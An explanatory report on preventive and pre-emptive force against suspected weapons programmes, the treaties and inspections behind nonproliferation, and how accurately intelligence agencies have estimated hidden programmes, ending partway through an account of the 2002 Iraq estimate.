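# Military force against suspected weapons programmes, the intelligence behind it, and whether force could back an AI agreement

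## When states have used force against suspected weapons programmes

Since the Second World War, states have bombed, sabotaged, invaded or threatened other states to keep them from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The target has usually denied having a weapons programme, and the attacker has usually relied on secret intelligence that outsiders could not check. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities or materials in non-nuclear states since 1941, several of them during wars already under way. The force used has ranged from a single cruise-missile salvo to the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. Some researchers now propose that an agreement against building artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly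 all cognitive tasks) should rely on similar intelligence and, as a last resort, similar force, but others dispute that it could.

### The treaties and their inspectors

Nonproliferation is the rules and practices meant to keep more states from acquiring a class of weapon. The foundation of nuclear nonproliferation is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The five members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspection. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, along with access to equipment and knowledge. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary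 events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that nuclear material is not used for weapons, through declarations, measurements and inspections known as safeguards. Under a standard agreement, the state declares its nuclear material and IAEA inspectors check the declaration by auditing records, measuring stocks, sealing containers and installing cameras. On routine inspections they may visit only the points in a declared facility through which material should flow, so they largely miss any plant the state has not declared. A further agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives them access to the whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, usually at 24 hours' notice, and lets them take environmental samples elsewhere.

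The difference affects what the IAEA can conclude about a state. In 2024, 137 states had both agreements in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, but for another 61 it could conclude this only about declared material. The number of states with the broader conclusion was still 75 in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU statement agenda item 5c safeguards*. The NPT does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept safeguards, though all five have voluntarily placed some civilian sites under them, according to the Arms Control Association.

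Even full access would leave gaps. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, points out that inspectors are unlikely to find a finished weapon and will more probably find signs of weapons-related work. The standard agreement therefore covers nuclear material that has gone to "purposes unknown", and it allows the agency's Board of Governors to report a state when inspectors cannot verify that no material has been diverted. Carlson thinks the proper standard of proof is the balance of probabilities. Some weapons work, such as computer modelling and tests of conventional explosives, uses no nuclear material, and inspectors are much less able to check it. Inspectors also need the state's consent. They visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the attacks of June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, and Iran has kept them out of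 the bombed sites since.

Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons outright, with no recognised group of possessors. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has 189 parties, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). It has no inspectorate, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has one, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

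None of these treaties authorises its members to use force to enforce it. The NPT has no clause on the subject, and its preamble recalls the duty under the UN Charter to refrain from the threat or use of force. Under the IAEA Statute, the Board calls on an offending state to remedy the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The agency itself can penalise the state only by cutting off assistance, recalling materials and suspending membership rights. A party to the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects a breach may submit a complaint, with all possible evidence, to the Security Council (United Nations, 2004). Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, allows members to recommend collective measures "in conformity with international law" and sends the gravest cases to the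 Security Council.

The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either. Between 2006 and 2010 it ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment. *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) reports that Iran did not comply with most of what the resolutions required. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board again found Iran in non-compliance but delayed reporting it to the Council (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2025). Israel attacked Iran the next day. The Board did not send the report until September 2026, after a vote of 23 to three. Because Russia and China voted against and hold vetoes, Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, thought concrete action unlikely. In October the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for access at a Council meeting (Al-Monitor,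 *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Western governments were still pressing Iran to let inspectors back on 19 November (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

### Why one plant can serve two purposes

Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Natural uranium is about 0.7% U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and centrifuges raise that share by removing the heavier U-238. According to The Straits Times' *What we know about Iran’s nuclear programme*, most power reactors need roughly 3.7% U-235, uranium above 20% counts as highly enriched, and weapons typically use about 90%. Most of the enrichment work comes early. For each kilogram of U-235, natural uranium contains about 140 kg of U-238, reactor fuel about 26 kg and weapons-grade uranium about 0.1 kg, so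 making reactor fuel already removes about four-fifths of the U-238 that must be removed for a weapon. A couple of hundred centrifuges could enrich uranium from 60%, the level Iran reached, to 90% in weeks or months. Reactors pose a similar problem, because some of their uranium fuel turns into plutonium as it burns, and a chemical plant can extract that plutonium for new fuel or for weapons.

### Prevention, pre-emption and the bomb that does not yet exist

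A preventive strike is meant to stop a threat that may arise later, when the target is neither attacking nor about to attack. Berenji (2025), in *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability*, gives the example of Israel's June 2025 attack on Iran, which Israel launched while Iran was weaker instead of waiting for it to acquire nuclear weapons. A pre-emptive strike hits an opponent that the attacker believes is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, although historians still disagree about whether Egypt meant to attack.

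Governments blur the line between pre-emptive and preventive force, partly because pre-emption is easier to justify under international law. When President Trump announced the war of February 2026, he spoke of "eliminating imminent threats", as The Indian Express' *The status of Iran’s nuclear programme* reported. But the dangers he described were later ones. He cited a continuing nuclear programme and plans for missiles that could reach the United States, according to PBS News' *Read Trump's full statement on Iran attacks* (2026).

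Intelligence agencies also judge what a state could build (its capability) separately from what its leaders have decided to build (their intent). Before June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Murphy cites an IAEA yardstick by which that was enough for ten weapons if enriched further, but Iran's government denied wanting nuclear weapons. Breakout time is the estimated time a state needs to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. In February 2026 the US envoy Steve Witkoff claimed that Iran was probably a week from having bomb-making material, which independent experts disputed. Even a correct breakout estimate leaves out the work of casting the metal and building a device around it.

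### The cases

The best-known uses and threats of force run from 1942 to 2026.

| Date | Target | Who acted | Means | What they alleged | What later came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Heavy-water plant, German-occupied Norway (main bombing 1943) | Britain, United States, Norwegian saboteurs | Commando raids, bombing, sinking of a ferry | Heavy water would serve a German bomb | Germany never came close to a bomb |
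| June 1981 | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Israel | Air raid | The reactor would yield plutonium for bombs | Iraq went on to run a secret enrichment programme |
| Jan–Feb 1991 | Weapons sites across Iraq | US-led coalition | Bombing during the Gulf War | Iraq was pursuing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | The nuclear programme was far larger than estimated; some sites escaped |
| 1994 | Yongbyon, North Korea | United States | Threat only | North Korea was making plutonium for bombs | A deal froze the site; North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |
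| Aug 1998 | Al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant, Sudan | United States | Cruise missiles | The plant was linked to making the nerve agent VX | No public proof of weapons production |
| Dec 1998 | Military and weapons sites, Iraq | United States, Britain | Missiles and aircraft | Iraq was hiding weapons and obstructing inspectors | Post-2003 searches found no hidden stockpiles |
| March 2003 | Iraq | US-led coalition | Invasion | Iraq had chemical and biological stocks and a revived nuclear programme | Only old chemical munitions; no revived programme |
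| Sept 2007 | Al-Kibar, Syria | Israel | Air raid | Syria was building a plutonium reactor with North Korean help | The IAEA judged in 2011 that it was very likely a reactor |
| About 2007–10 | Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | United States and Israel, by press accounts | Stuxnet, a computer worm | Enrichment would give Iran a route to a bomb | About 1,000 centrifuges lost, by one outside estimate; enrichment went on |
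| Aug–Sept 2013 | Syrian government forces | United States | Threat only | The government had killed civilians with sarin | Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals; its declaration was incomplete |
| April 2017 | Shayrat air base, Syria | United States | Cruise missiles | Aircraft from the base had dropped sarin | A UN–OPCW inquiry blamed the government |
| April 2018 | Three chemical weapons sites, Syria | United States, Britain, France | Missiles | The government had used chemical weapons at Douma | OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian air force for a chlorine attack |
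| June 2025 | Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, Iran | Israel, United States | Air strikes, including bunker-busting bombs | Iran was close to a bomb | Heavy damage; nobody outside Iran can account for the uranium |
| From Feb 2026 | Iran, including Natanz | United States, Israel | Air and missile strikes | Iran was continuing its nuclear programme | Still unverified: inspectors have no access to the bombed sites |

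In the Syrian cases from 2013 to 2018, states were responding to the use of a banned weapon, and the evidence included victims. In every other case, the attacker acted on a forecast or an inference about hidden work.

Fuhrmann records further attacks during wars. Iranian jets slightly damaged Osirak in September 1980, eight months before the Israeli raid, and Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr several times from 1984. In January 1993 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah, near Baghdad, to punish Iraq for not fully complying with UN-mandated inspections. Of all the nuclear cases, this is the closest to using force to support an inspection regime. Information on the most recent case is limited. According to *Ιράν* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, the IAEA confirmed on 3 March 2026 that bombing had again damaged Natanz, mainly at its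 entrances.

Formal IAEA findings of non-compliance have seldom preceded attacks. Carlson lists six states that the agency had reported for non-compliance by 2022: Iraq in 1991, Romania in 1992, North Korea in 1993, Libya in 2004, Iran in 2006 and Syria in 2011. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which was under safeguards, ten years before the finding against Iraq, and Syria's al-Kibar reactor four years before the finding against Syria. No state attacked Romania or Libya over their nuclear work.

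### The programmes that no one stopped by force

Five states built nuclear arsenals without suffering a strike that might have prevented it, though other states planned or considered attacks on some of them. According to Fuhrmann, Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's main facility at Dimona during the crisis of 1967. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona in 1991, long after Israel had the bomb, and missed by a wide margin. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian installations in 1984. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help against a South African enrichment plant and got no encouragement. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. North Korea has tested nuclear devices six times since 2006, and no state has attacked its programme.

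President Kennedy had likewise weighed an attack on China's programme, with options that included tactical nuclear weapons, before China's first test in 1964.

Treaty membership does not explain which states were spared. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and South Africa joined only in 1991, after ending its programme, so none of the four was breaking an NPT promise when it built its weapons. But North Korea was also spared, although it had joined and the IAEA had found it in breach. Iraq was a member with inspectors at its reactor when Israel destroyed it in 1981. Fuhrmann finds that relations between attacker and target are a better guide. Attackers have struck rivals with whom they had a history of violent conflict, and every non-nuclear state they struck was undemocratic. Programmes were also easier to attack when they depended on a single facility, as Iraq's did in 1981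 and Syria's did in 2007, whereas Iran had at least half a dozen important facilities.

It is less clear how far fear of the consequences restrains attackers. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps examined every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck or seriously considered striking another's nuclear infrastructure. Their results suggest that states were more likely to attack when they expected the other state to use the bomb or behave aggressively, and that the prospect of retaliation or condemnation did not deter them. Yet Fuhrmann's own case histories include leaders who held back because of the likely consequences. Indian officials feared condemnation, and George W. Bush declined Israel's request to bomb al-Kibar because he expected "severe blowback". There have been so few attacks that such fears could decide individual cases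 without showing up in the overall pattern.

### Two doctrines of enforcement

Israel is one of two governments that have announced a general policy of such strikes as well as defending particular ones. Days after the Osirak raid, the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, said, "We shall not allow any enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction". Berenji describes the resulting Begin doctrine as a refusal to let states that seek Israel's elimination develop such weapons, and counts the attacks of 1981, 2007 and 2025 as applications of it. The doctrine is narrower than a nonproliferation norm because it covers only Israel's enemies and comes from a state that has stayed outside the NPT. It also depends on Israel finding the programme. The BESA Center's *Israel’s Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025), a sympathetic comparison of the three attacks, acknowledges that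 Israeli intelligence completely missed Libya's programme, which ended in 2003 under American and British pressure.

The National Security Strategy that George W. Bush issued in September 2002 argued that deterrence, which had held the Soviet Union in check, might fail against "rogue states" and terrorists. It invoked the old right to pre-empt an imminent attack and proposed adapting the idea of imminence to enemies who could hide their weapons and strike without warning. Bush wrote in his introduction that the United States would act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed". The strategy called this pre-emption, but acting that early is prevention. It added that Washington would not use force in every case and that other nations should not use pre-emption as a pretext for aggression, but it gave them no test for distinguishing pre-emption from aggression. A companion strategy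 that December placed counterproliferation, which covered interdiction, defences and destroying an enemy's weapons before use, alongside treaties and export controls. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003.

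## How agencies estimate a hidden weapons programme, and how often they are wrong

Intelligence analysts have only incomplete evidence of a secret weapons programme. They decide which pieces belong together, judge what the state could build and what its leaders intend, and attach a probability and a confidence level to their conclusions. In the United States, the most formal version of this assessment is the National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the intelligence agencies' coordinated view. In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee writes the equivalent. Mistakes can enter at any stage, and the leaders who read the finished assessment seldom see the raw reports that would reveal an early mistake.

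### Collecting the traces

Agencies rely on six main kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead in its own way.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial imagery | Buildings, power lines, cooling equipment, tunnelling | Roofs hide the contents, and a civilian plant may look the same |
| Intercepted communications | Orders, names, shipments | Eavesdroppers hear fragments; officials use couriers or stage conversations |
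| Human sources | Plans, decisions, the layout of a site | Sources exaggerate, pass on hearsay or invent |
| Procurement records | Purchases of special metals, pumps and machine tools | The goods have civilian uses, and front companies disguise the buyer |
| Environmental samples | Particles of uranium or plutonium, and how enriched they are | Particles can arrive on second-hand equipment |
| Inspectors' reports | Measured stocks and activity at declared plants | Inspectors see mainly what the state has declared |

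A government that knows others are watching can arrange what they see. Argentina began work on an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1978, and only about a dozen people in the country knew of the whole project. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, by Bollfrass, compares American, British and West German estimates of the Indian and Argentine programmes. It quotes a former Argentine official as saying that when satellite images led the US embassy's nuclear attaché to ask for an inspection, the Argentines camouflaged everything and staged a false visit, and the attaché left without having talked to anyone. The political scientist Robert Jervis points out in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that analysts who know a government may be deceiving them also give less weight to accurate reports.

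Purchases are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the equipment for enriching uranium also has civilian buyers. In a separate article for Good Authority, Bollfrass reports that intelligence assessments were typically less accurate for programmes that imported heavily, although a foreign supply chain should be easier to follow. British and American intelligence watched the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan when he started out as an importer of nuclear goods, but still underestimated Pakistan's progress. Inspections helped more. Estimates tended to be better where IAEA inspections were stricter, even when the inspectors were only checking the accounts of declared plants, because their presence made secret work harder to hide.

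Samples can identify nuclear material precisely without showing how it got there. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, and the IAEA later concluded that most of them had probably arrived on centrifuge parts from Pakistan.

Human sources can report things that photographs don't show, such as a decision made in a private meeting. But they may want money, asylum or the fall of the government they describe, which gives them a reason to lie. An agency can test a source by asking for details that it already knows or can check. This is harder when a friendly foreign intelligence service controls the source and won't let anyone else question him. That happened with an Iraqi defector whose fabricated claims American officials used to argue for war in 2003.

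### Joining the fragments

A defector may tell the same story to a foreign intelligence service, an exile group and a journalist. The foreign service passes on a summary without naming him, the exile group sends in its own version, and an embassy reports the newspaper article. An analyst in Washington now has three reports that seem to confirm one another, though all three come from one man. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting, and it is difficult to detect because agencies hide their sources' identities to protect them.

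Analysts also fill the gaps between fragments with assumptions. Between 1957 and 1961, American estimates overstated the Soviet Union's ability to build and deploy intercontinental missiles. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but started from different assumptions, and they came closer to the truth. They then did rather poorly on shorter-range missiles, so they were not simply better at the job.

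An assumption does most harm when it changes how analysts interpret missing evidence. Analysts who are convinced that a state is hiding something can take a search that finds nothing as proof that the state hides it well. American analysts reasoned partly in this way about Iraq in 2002.

### What one more report is worth

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much these errors matter. Suppose that states come under suspicion in 1,000 cases, and that 100 of these involve a real weapons programme. A certain sign, such as the purchase of a particular alloy, appears in 80% of the real programmes and 20% of the innocent cases, or 80 and 180 cases respectively. The probability that a state showing the sign has a programme is therefore 80/260, or about 31%. That is three times the original 10%, but the state is still more than twice as likely to be innocent.

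A second, independent report of the same strength would flag 80% of the remaining 80 real programmes and 20% of the remaining 180 innocent cases. That leaves 64 real programmes and 36 innocent cases, so the probability of a real programme rises to 64%. If the second report merely repeats the first source, it removes no innocent cases and the probability stays at 31%. An analyst who mistakes the repeat for an independent report will wrongly raise the estimate to 64%.

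The same calculation can be written in odds. The odds of a programme start at 1 to 9. Each independent report multiplies them by four, because the sign is four times as common in real programmes (80%) as in innocent cases (20%). One report gives odds of 4 to 9 and two give 16 to 9.

Two signs can come from separate sources and still not be independent, because one innocent fact may explain both. If a new plant makes civilian reactor fuel, for example, that explains both a satellite photograph of the plant and a customs record of pumps delivered to it. The customs record then raises the odds by much less than a factor of four. An agency often gains more from one sign that innocent states rarely show. A sign that appeared in 80% of real programmes and only 5% of innocent cases would by itself raise the probability of a weapons programme from 10% to 64%.

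In the same example, an analyst who looks for the sign and does not find it should lower the probability from 10% to about 3%, because the sign is missing in 20 of the real programmes and 720 of the innocent cases. Its absence would be evidence for a programme only if real programmes lacked the sign more often than innocent cases did. The probability cannot rise both when the sign is found and when it is not, and if an analyst reasons as though it can, no search will correct a mistaken belief.

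Nobody knows these percentages well, because few states have tried to build nuclear weapons and analysts have to guess how often an innocent state would make the same purchases. The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. If that were 50%, one report would raise it to 80% and two independent reports would raise it to 94%.

### Capability and intent

Analysts judge what a state could build mainly from physical evidence, such as its uranium stocks, the number of its centrifuges and the skills of its engineers. Evidence of intent is scarcer. Jervis notes that often only a few people know a state's intentions, which can change quickly. American satellites photographed India's nuclear sites in the 1960s, but the pictures could not show whether India would build a bomb, because its own government had not decided. Researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL)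 reported that a model combining technical and social factors predicted proliferation better than one that used either alone.

Judgements of capability and intent can go wrong separately. In October 1964, days after China's first nuclear test, US analysts estimated a better than even chance that India would decide to develop nuclear weapons within a few years, and judged that it could have about a dozen by 1970. India exploded a device in 1974, but according to Bollfrass it decided on an arsenal only in 1989. With Argentina, the error was about capability. American and British analysts wrote assessments that did not mention the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, but they correctly judged that Argentina was not set on a bomb. The CIA claimed in 1985 to have known about the plant since 1981, and historians still dispute what Argentina wanted it for. The 2007 US estimate on Iran greatly changed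 the judgement of intent but left the judgement of capability much as it was, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Behind Iran’s nuclear weapons “halt”* (2008).

Where intent is unclear, analysts may assume the worst. The CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a retrospective on its Soviet analysis, describes how estimators leaned towards the most plausible worst case because they believed that an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead to more defences than needed. That reasoning suits a government deciding how many missiles to build for its own defence, but it is much less safe for one deciding whether to bomb another country, because wrongly concluding that a weapons programme exists may start a war.

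### Probability and confidence

The finished judgement should state both its probability, which is how likely it is to be true, and a confidence level, which is how good the evidence behind it is. "High confidence" therefore does not mean "almost certain". An analyst might put the chance of a secret plant at 60% after years of inspections, or at 60% on the word of one untested defector. Confidence should be low in the second case, because one new report could change the figure a lot.

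Estimates can also be misread, because "probably" may mean 55% to one reader and 90% to another. American analysts now use a common scale, on which "likely" means 55 to 80% and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* argues that estimates should convey how uncertain analysts are instead of giving a single best answer.

National security officials tend to be overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of some 2,000 of them, found the same biases that are common among the general public, even though officials have strong incentives to judge uncertainty well. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. A short exercise is very different from a disputed estimate in a crisis, but the result suggests that at least some overconfidence can be corrected.

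### How often the estimates have been wrong

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates board from 1952 to 1967, wrote that people constantly asked estimators for their batting average and that no question was harder to answer. *How Good Is Your Batting Average?* (2016), in the CIA's journal, describes an early attempt to answer it, which Kent led with his deputy, Abbot Smith. In the CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates*, an insider explains that he gave up trying to work out such a score because the agencies had produced 1,200 to 1,500 national estimates in under twenty years, containing at least 25,000 separate judgements. *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* (2013), by Friedman and Zeckhauser, reports that the US intelligence agencies have never systematically scored their estimates. The agencies study prominent failures, which cannot show how often their estimates are right.

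Estimates are also hard to score as simply right or wrong. In 1969 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India's first nuclear explosion came five years and four months later, so the prediction was technically correct, but a minister who relied on it would have been badly prepared.

The best-known count of errors is by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, in their 2014 article *Misestimation*. An early version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), examined US intelligence on 16 of the 25 states that scholars think tried to develop nuclear weapons. It found that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right. By 2010 Montgomery counted nine of the 16 cases as overestimates, including Libya, North Korea and Iran, according to Koch's article *Weapons grade*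 in the University of Chicago's magazine. The other seven were a mixture of underestimates and correct estimates.

The early version tested four kinds of explanation and found that policy mattered most, although culture, organisation and institutions also contributed. Montgomery's example was North Korea. In the 1990s, while Washington was still engaging with the country diplomatically, US analysts thought it was on the way to a few plutonium bombs. After relations soured in the early 2000s, they also began to warn of a large uranium-enrichment effort. Montgomery considered that warning dubious and thought that the estimates had followed policy. But in November 2010, a few months after he presented his findings, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges. This does not prove that the 2002 warning was right about how far the work had got, but it shows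 that a count of errors can become outdated when a hidden programme comes to light.

US intelligence did better in a larger and more detailed dataset. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, coded close to 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries would seek nuclear weapons. Close to 80% were correct, meaning that analysts gave the event better than even odds and it happened in the stated period, or gave it worse than even odds and it did not.

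The average masks a sharp improvement, from 39% of assessments correct in the 1957 estimate to 92% in the 1960 estimate, according to Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*. The early errors were mostly false positives. Analysts wrongly attributed nuclear ambitions to Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany at least twice each. The early estimates were also overconfident. Only six of the 14 judgements that analysts expressed as certainties in 1957 and 1958 came true, compared with 29 of 31 from 1960 to 1966.

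For a government that might act on a warning, the most useful figure is the share of proliferation predictions that came true. That share rose from 44% in the 1950s estimates to 84% in those of the 1960s, and it was 89% in a 1974 estimate, so the improvement lasted at least a few years. Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures. He argues against several other explanations, including new satellites, which mostly photographed countries other than those for which the estimates improved.

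However, the dataset contains no assessments of Iraq, Iran, Syria, Libya or North Korea, which are the hardest cases. Many of its judgements concern American allies, whose governments and newspapers were relatively easy for US officials to follow. About a fifth of the assessments, 54 in all, used words such as "could" or "might" and were too vague to score. Vagueness can protect an agency's reputation, and Bollfrass remarks that West Germany's intelligence service reported on India with so little analysis that it had few chances to be wrong.

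Bollfrass's own figures go further than Miller's and contradict the usual belief that agencies exaggerate. He calculated for Good Authority that American and British estimates of nuclear programmes were right well over 90% of the time, while those of continental European services were wrong half the time. He also found that, since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. In the Indian and Argentine cases, he found clear overestimates in only a minority of judgements, mainly when analysts expected a rival's bomb to set off an arms race.

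These results conflict less than they seem to. Montgomery and Mount gave each country's programme one verdict, so a programme could count as overestimated despite a long run of sound reports. They also looked only at states that had tried to get the bomb, so the errors they counted concern how far a programme had got and exclude false alarms about states that had none. Miller and Bollfrass scored individual judgements, many of them correct statements that nothing was happening. Forecasts of when a state would get the bomb have a poorer record. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed six decades of these forecasts and found that most were too pessimistic, with independent experts more pessimistic than intelligence agencies. One reason may be that analysts took the early programmes as their model. The dedicated weapons projects begun before 1970 all succeeded, in about seven years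 on average. Of the ten begun since, only three had succeeded by the early 2010s, after about seventeen years on average.

None of these studies measures how often an agency is wrong about a hostile, secretive state that its own government is thinking of attacking. There have been too few such cases to calculate a reliable error rate.

### Two programmes that were further along than anyone thought

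The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence agencies had given 1953 as the most probable date, as Houghton (2014) recounts in *(W)Archives*. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need twenty years to build a bomb, and President Truman doubted it ever would. American industrialists also thought little of Soviet industry. The Americans knew that a Soviet project existed but misjudged when it would succeed. They misjudged Soviet engineering and did not know how much the project had gained from espionage. They learned of the test only when an aircraft collected radioactive debris over the Pacific.

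Houghton's later book, as summarised in Jackson's introduction to a *Book Review Roundtable* on it, argues that nuclear intelligence on Germany succeeded because Groves controlled all of it, and that the effort against the Soviet Union failed because it lacked that central control. This explanation is hard to test because there are only two cases, and the Soviet Union was far harder to penetrate than wartime Germany.

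Before 1991, foreign agencies failed to detect a whole branch of Iraq's nuclear programme, its effort to enrich uranium. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraq worked on enrichment in undeclared buildings. Its main method used large electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes. Few people were looking for this method because the United States had used it for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned it as wasteful. Iraq could also make much of the equipment itself, without buying the centrifuge parts that foreign agencies watched for. When the bombing began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. After the war, inspectors helped by a defector found more than twenty.

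Such a surprise can affect later estimates. *Article Review 119* (Bakich, 2019) discusses Cullen Nutt's research on how an earlier failure influences later judgements of nuclear programmes. After 1991, analysts had good reason to think Iraq was probably hiding something. They started from a probability nearer 50% than 10%, so they needed little further evidence to become nearly certain.

Friendly states have also escaped notice. As late as 1985, West German intelligence had not found proof that Israel had operational nuclear weapons, according to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*. By then Israel had possessed them for well over a decade.

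### Whether good analysis can still give the wrong answer

Jervis separates two meanings of intelligence failure. An estimate may not match the facts, or the analysis may fall short of what one can reasonably expect. He thinks people are mistaken when they infer bad analysis from a wrong answer, as they tend to do, because hiding is usually easier than seeking and the conclusion that the evidence best supports may still be false. In the worked example, two independent reports gave a 64% probability that a programme existed. An analyst who reports that figure has made no error, even though there will be no programme in 36 cases out of 100.

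Jervis applies this to Iraq in 2002. He concludes that the analysts made significant errors, but that at several points their inferences fit the information better than the truth did. Better work would have made them less certain but would not have led them to a fundamentally different conclusion.

Critics reply that agencies could remove the causes of the large failures, and Jervis himself supplies much of the evidence. He finds that analysts often failed to state testable hypotheses, left crucial assumptions unexamined, and did not ask what evidence they should see if they were right. Before the Iranian revolution of 1979, the CIA's analysts assumed that the Shah would crack down hard if his position were seriously threatened, so they took his restraint as a sign that he was safe. Events could prove them wrong only when it was too late. The Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*,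 a review of Jervis's book, calls this a logic trap of the analysts' own making.

The statistical record also partly supports the critics. Bad luck alone would not explain why errors leaned towards official policy, as Montgomery says they did, or why the same agency improved so much between 1957 and 1960. There is less agreement on a remedy. Montgomery mainly recommends separating intelligence work from the policy environment, whereas *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, urges agencies to cultivate good relations with policymakers, arguing that even a perfect estimate is useless until it reaches a receptive reader.

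The effect of better methods on an estimate depends largely on what analysts believed at the outset. Suppose they discover that two reports came from one source. If they began by giving the programme a 50% chance of existing, the discovery lowers their estimate from 94% to 80%, and they still conclude that the programme probably exists. This resembles Jervis's account of Iraq. If they began at 10%, the estimate falls from 64% to 31%, and they conclude that the programme probably doesn't exist. Analysts therefore need to state what they assumed before the latest reports arrived, and why.

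## Iraq 2003: how a wrong estimate became a case for war

In a National Intelligence Estimate completed on 1 October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade. Congress authorised the use of force ten days later. After the invasion of March 2003, an American-led search team, the Iraq Survey Group, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks in the early 1990s and had never revived its nuclear programme. The agencies had been right about little except missiles, some of which exceeded the range the UN allowed. The most detailed account of what went wrong is the 2005 *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a presidential panel led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb.

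US policy on Iraq was moving ahead before the intelligence estimate of its weapons was written. In May 2002 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates such estimates, for a public paper on Iraq's weapons, though the agencies had written no classified estimate to base it on. They began one only after a senator requested it on 9 September, and they had three weeks for work that normally takes months.

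Analysts started from Iraq's record of using chemical weapons in the 1980s, hiding much of its nuclear work before 1991 and never fully accounting for its old stocks. The WMD Commission thought it reasonable to suspect from this record that Iraq was hiding weapons again. Over time, however, analysts came to presume that it was and to demand proof that Iraq did not have weapons. They expressed high confidence in their chemical and biological judgements and moderate confidence in the nuclear one.

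### Aluminium tubes

In March 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminium alloy, and obtained samples when a shipment was seized abroad. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's experts on conventional weapons, thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident.

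The army centre was wrong. Iraq had told the IAEA in 1996 that it used the same alloy in an 81-millimetre rocket, and the new tubes had exactly the same dimensions as that rocket's body, including wall thickness. The Energy Department had published those dimensions within the government in August 2001, but the centre's two main rocket analysts said they did not know them. Iraq had copied the rocket from an Italian design, and in September 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the Italian specifications. The agency refused because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges.

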